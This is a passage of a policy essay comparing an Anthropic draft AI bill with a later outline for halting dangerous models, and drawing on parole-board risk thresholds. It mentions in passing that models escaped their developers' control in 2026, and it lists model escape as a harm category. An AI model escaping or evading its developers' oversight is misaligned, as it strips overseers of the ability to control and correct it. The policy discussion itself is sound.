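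The Commerce Department's letter about Fable showed that the government can already block a model in practice. This drew objections from several directions. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026) reports criticism from free-market policy analysts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the administration's approach "haphazard at best" in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026). A written procedure could prevent both hasty bans and a failure to act, but choosing the standard of proof would be difficult.

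In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge, who would sit in Washington, DC, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

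Those figures specify how severe the harm must be, but not how likely. A one-in-1,000 chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, far worse than an accident that is certain to kill 51. But a judge might decide that a one-in-1,000 risk is not "imminent". The bill would therefore leave the court to set the release threshold, using two adjectives as guidance.

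The rest of the procedure favours release. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) explains that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the bill does not also tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. In the formula from the first section, that is like counting the harm from a wrongful hold but not from a wrongful release.

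Anthropic's draft would require evaluators to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. However, evaluators could certify themselves, and the companies they assess could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits". The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would set standards for evaluators. Hashim considers the bill stronger overall, though he thinks Anthropic's draft deals better with company security and escaped models.

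Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft bill in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said the harm figures came from California law, and that the power to halt a model is substantial enough to need safeguards against abuse. He agreed that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". Anthropic's experience in June gives it good reason to want a court involved, but it also has an obvious interest in being hard to stop.

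Mowshowitz replies that the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. Workplace safety law, which Cimino cited as a comparison, already allows something like this. A court can order an employer to remove an imminent danger without hearing the employer first, but the order lasts at most five days. A similar rule for AI would have stopped Fable the same evening, then made officials justify the ban to a judge within a week. At that hearing, Anthropic could have shown what older models were able to do. Instead, Fable stayed offline for almost three weeks without such a hearing.

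It is also unclear whether the draft would prevent another letter like the one in June. *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案，拟将叫停前沿模型权力纳入联邦法院程序* (2026), from the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that other federal agencies could no longer halt a frontier model on their own. But Cimino said the bill would not replace export controls or other national security powers. If he is right, officials who could not meet the court's standard could use export controls again.

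Amodei's November proposal puts less of the burden on the government.

| | October draft bill | November outline |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines models | Evaluators who certify themselves and whom companies may pay | Evaluators inside the companies, alongside testing and audits |
| Who can stop a company | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The government, which could block risky training |
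| What happens without proof of imminent danger | The company can proceed | The company must still wait before using a much stronger model to build the next |

The last row matters most when evidence is ambiguous, and Anthropic says its own test results have become so. The October draft favours release when there is doubt, whereas doubt under the November outline leads to at least a short delay. The outline also applies during development, which would cover the period when models escaped in 2026, while the October draft concentrates on release and use.

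The October draft is legislative text, while Amodei calls the other document an early outline, so lawyers could still add an equally demanding standard of proof to it. The difference between the two also doesn't show that critics changed Anthropic's mind, because Amodei had already called for embedded evaluators and slower development in September, and Cimino said some of those ideas were too new to put into the draft. After the criticism, Anthropic did promise to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

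Neither proposal is law. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. The new Congress may pass a bill, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that the White House could resist it.

### When the public wants a different threshold

These rules and institutions all protect a threshold from pressure, but sometimes the pressure is justified. Experts have no special authority to decide how many wrongful holds to accept for each wrongful release, because that is a question about values. If voters come to think that boards have cared too little about victims, or that companies have taken risks with other people's lives, a system that ignores those voters is hard to defend. New York's parole board, which had probably been too strict, began releasing more people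 after critical press coverage in 2016. A board well insulated from that coverage might have kept refusing to release them.

Louisiana's officials make this argument for their 2024 parole laws. Landry campaigned on restricting parole and won, and the parole board's executive director says the laws "reflect the will of the citizens of Louisiana". They have a point, because the legislature passed the laws in public, anyone can read them, and voters can elect people who will repeal them. Georgia's board, by contrast, never announced that after 9/11 Muslims would need to be safer than other prisoners to win parole, and it might have had trouble defending such a rule if it had.

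A stable system can therefore let the public change the stated tolerance while preventing officials from quietly departing from it in single cases. If a legislature lowers the threshold from 10% to 5%, it openly gives more weight to wrongful releases, people can argue about the change, and the new threshold applies to everyone. If a board with a 10% threshold refuses to release a prisoner with a 7% risk because of yesterday's headlines, nobody has openly argued for a lower threshold, and the next prisoner with the same risk may go free.

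A rule adopted openly can still be unwise. The Louisiana senator who wrote the scoring law said unrealistic applications were crowding out deserving ones, but the number of cases the board heard had fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023. The label "low risk" also doesn't specify a probability, so voters can't tell from it alone what rate of reoffending they have refused to accept. Several legal scholars think applying the law to people already in prison may violate the constitutional ban on increasing punishments retroactively. A majority can set a stricter threshold for the future without changing the terms of sentences people are already serving.

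Publishing a risk threshold takes some courage, because a parole board that accepts a 10% risk will one day have to explain it to a victim's family. A politician may find it easier to promise that such a crime will never happen again. This is a reason for the legislature to set the threshold. Board members could then point to a rule that elected representatives had approved, and fear of blame would have less influence on the next case.

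Sometimes a single failure shows that the standard was too lax, and waiting for a legislature to act would be dangerous. An authority could then immediately suspend releases of the affected kind, provided that the suspension expires on a set date unless the authority publishes its evidence and changes the rule. The public would still get a stricter standard if it wanted one, and officials would have to say that they had adopted it.
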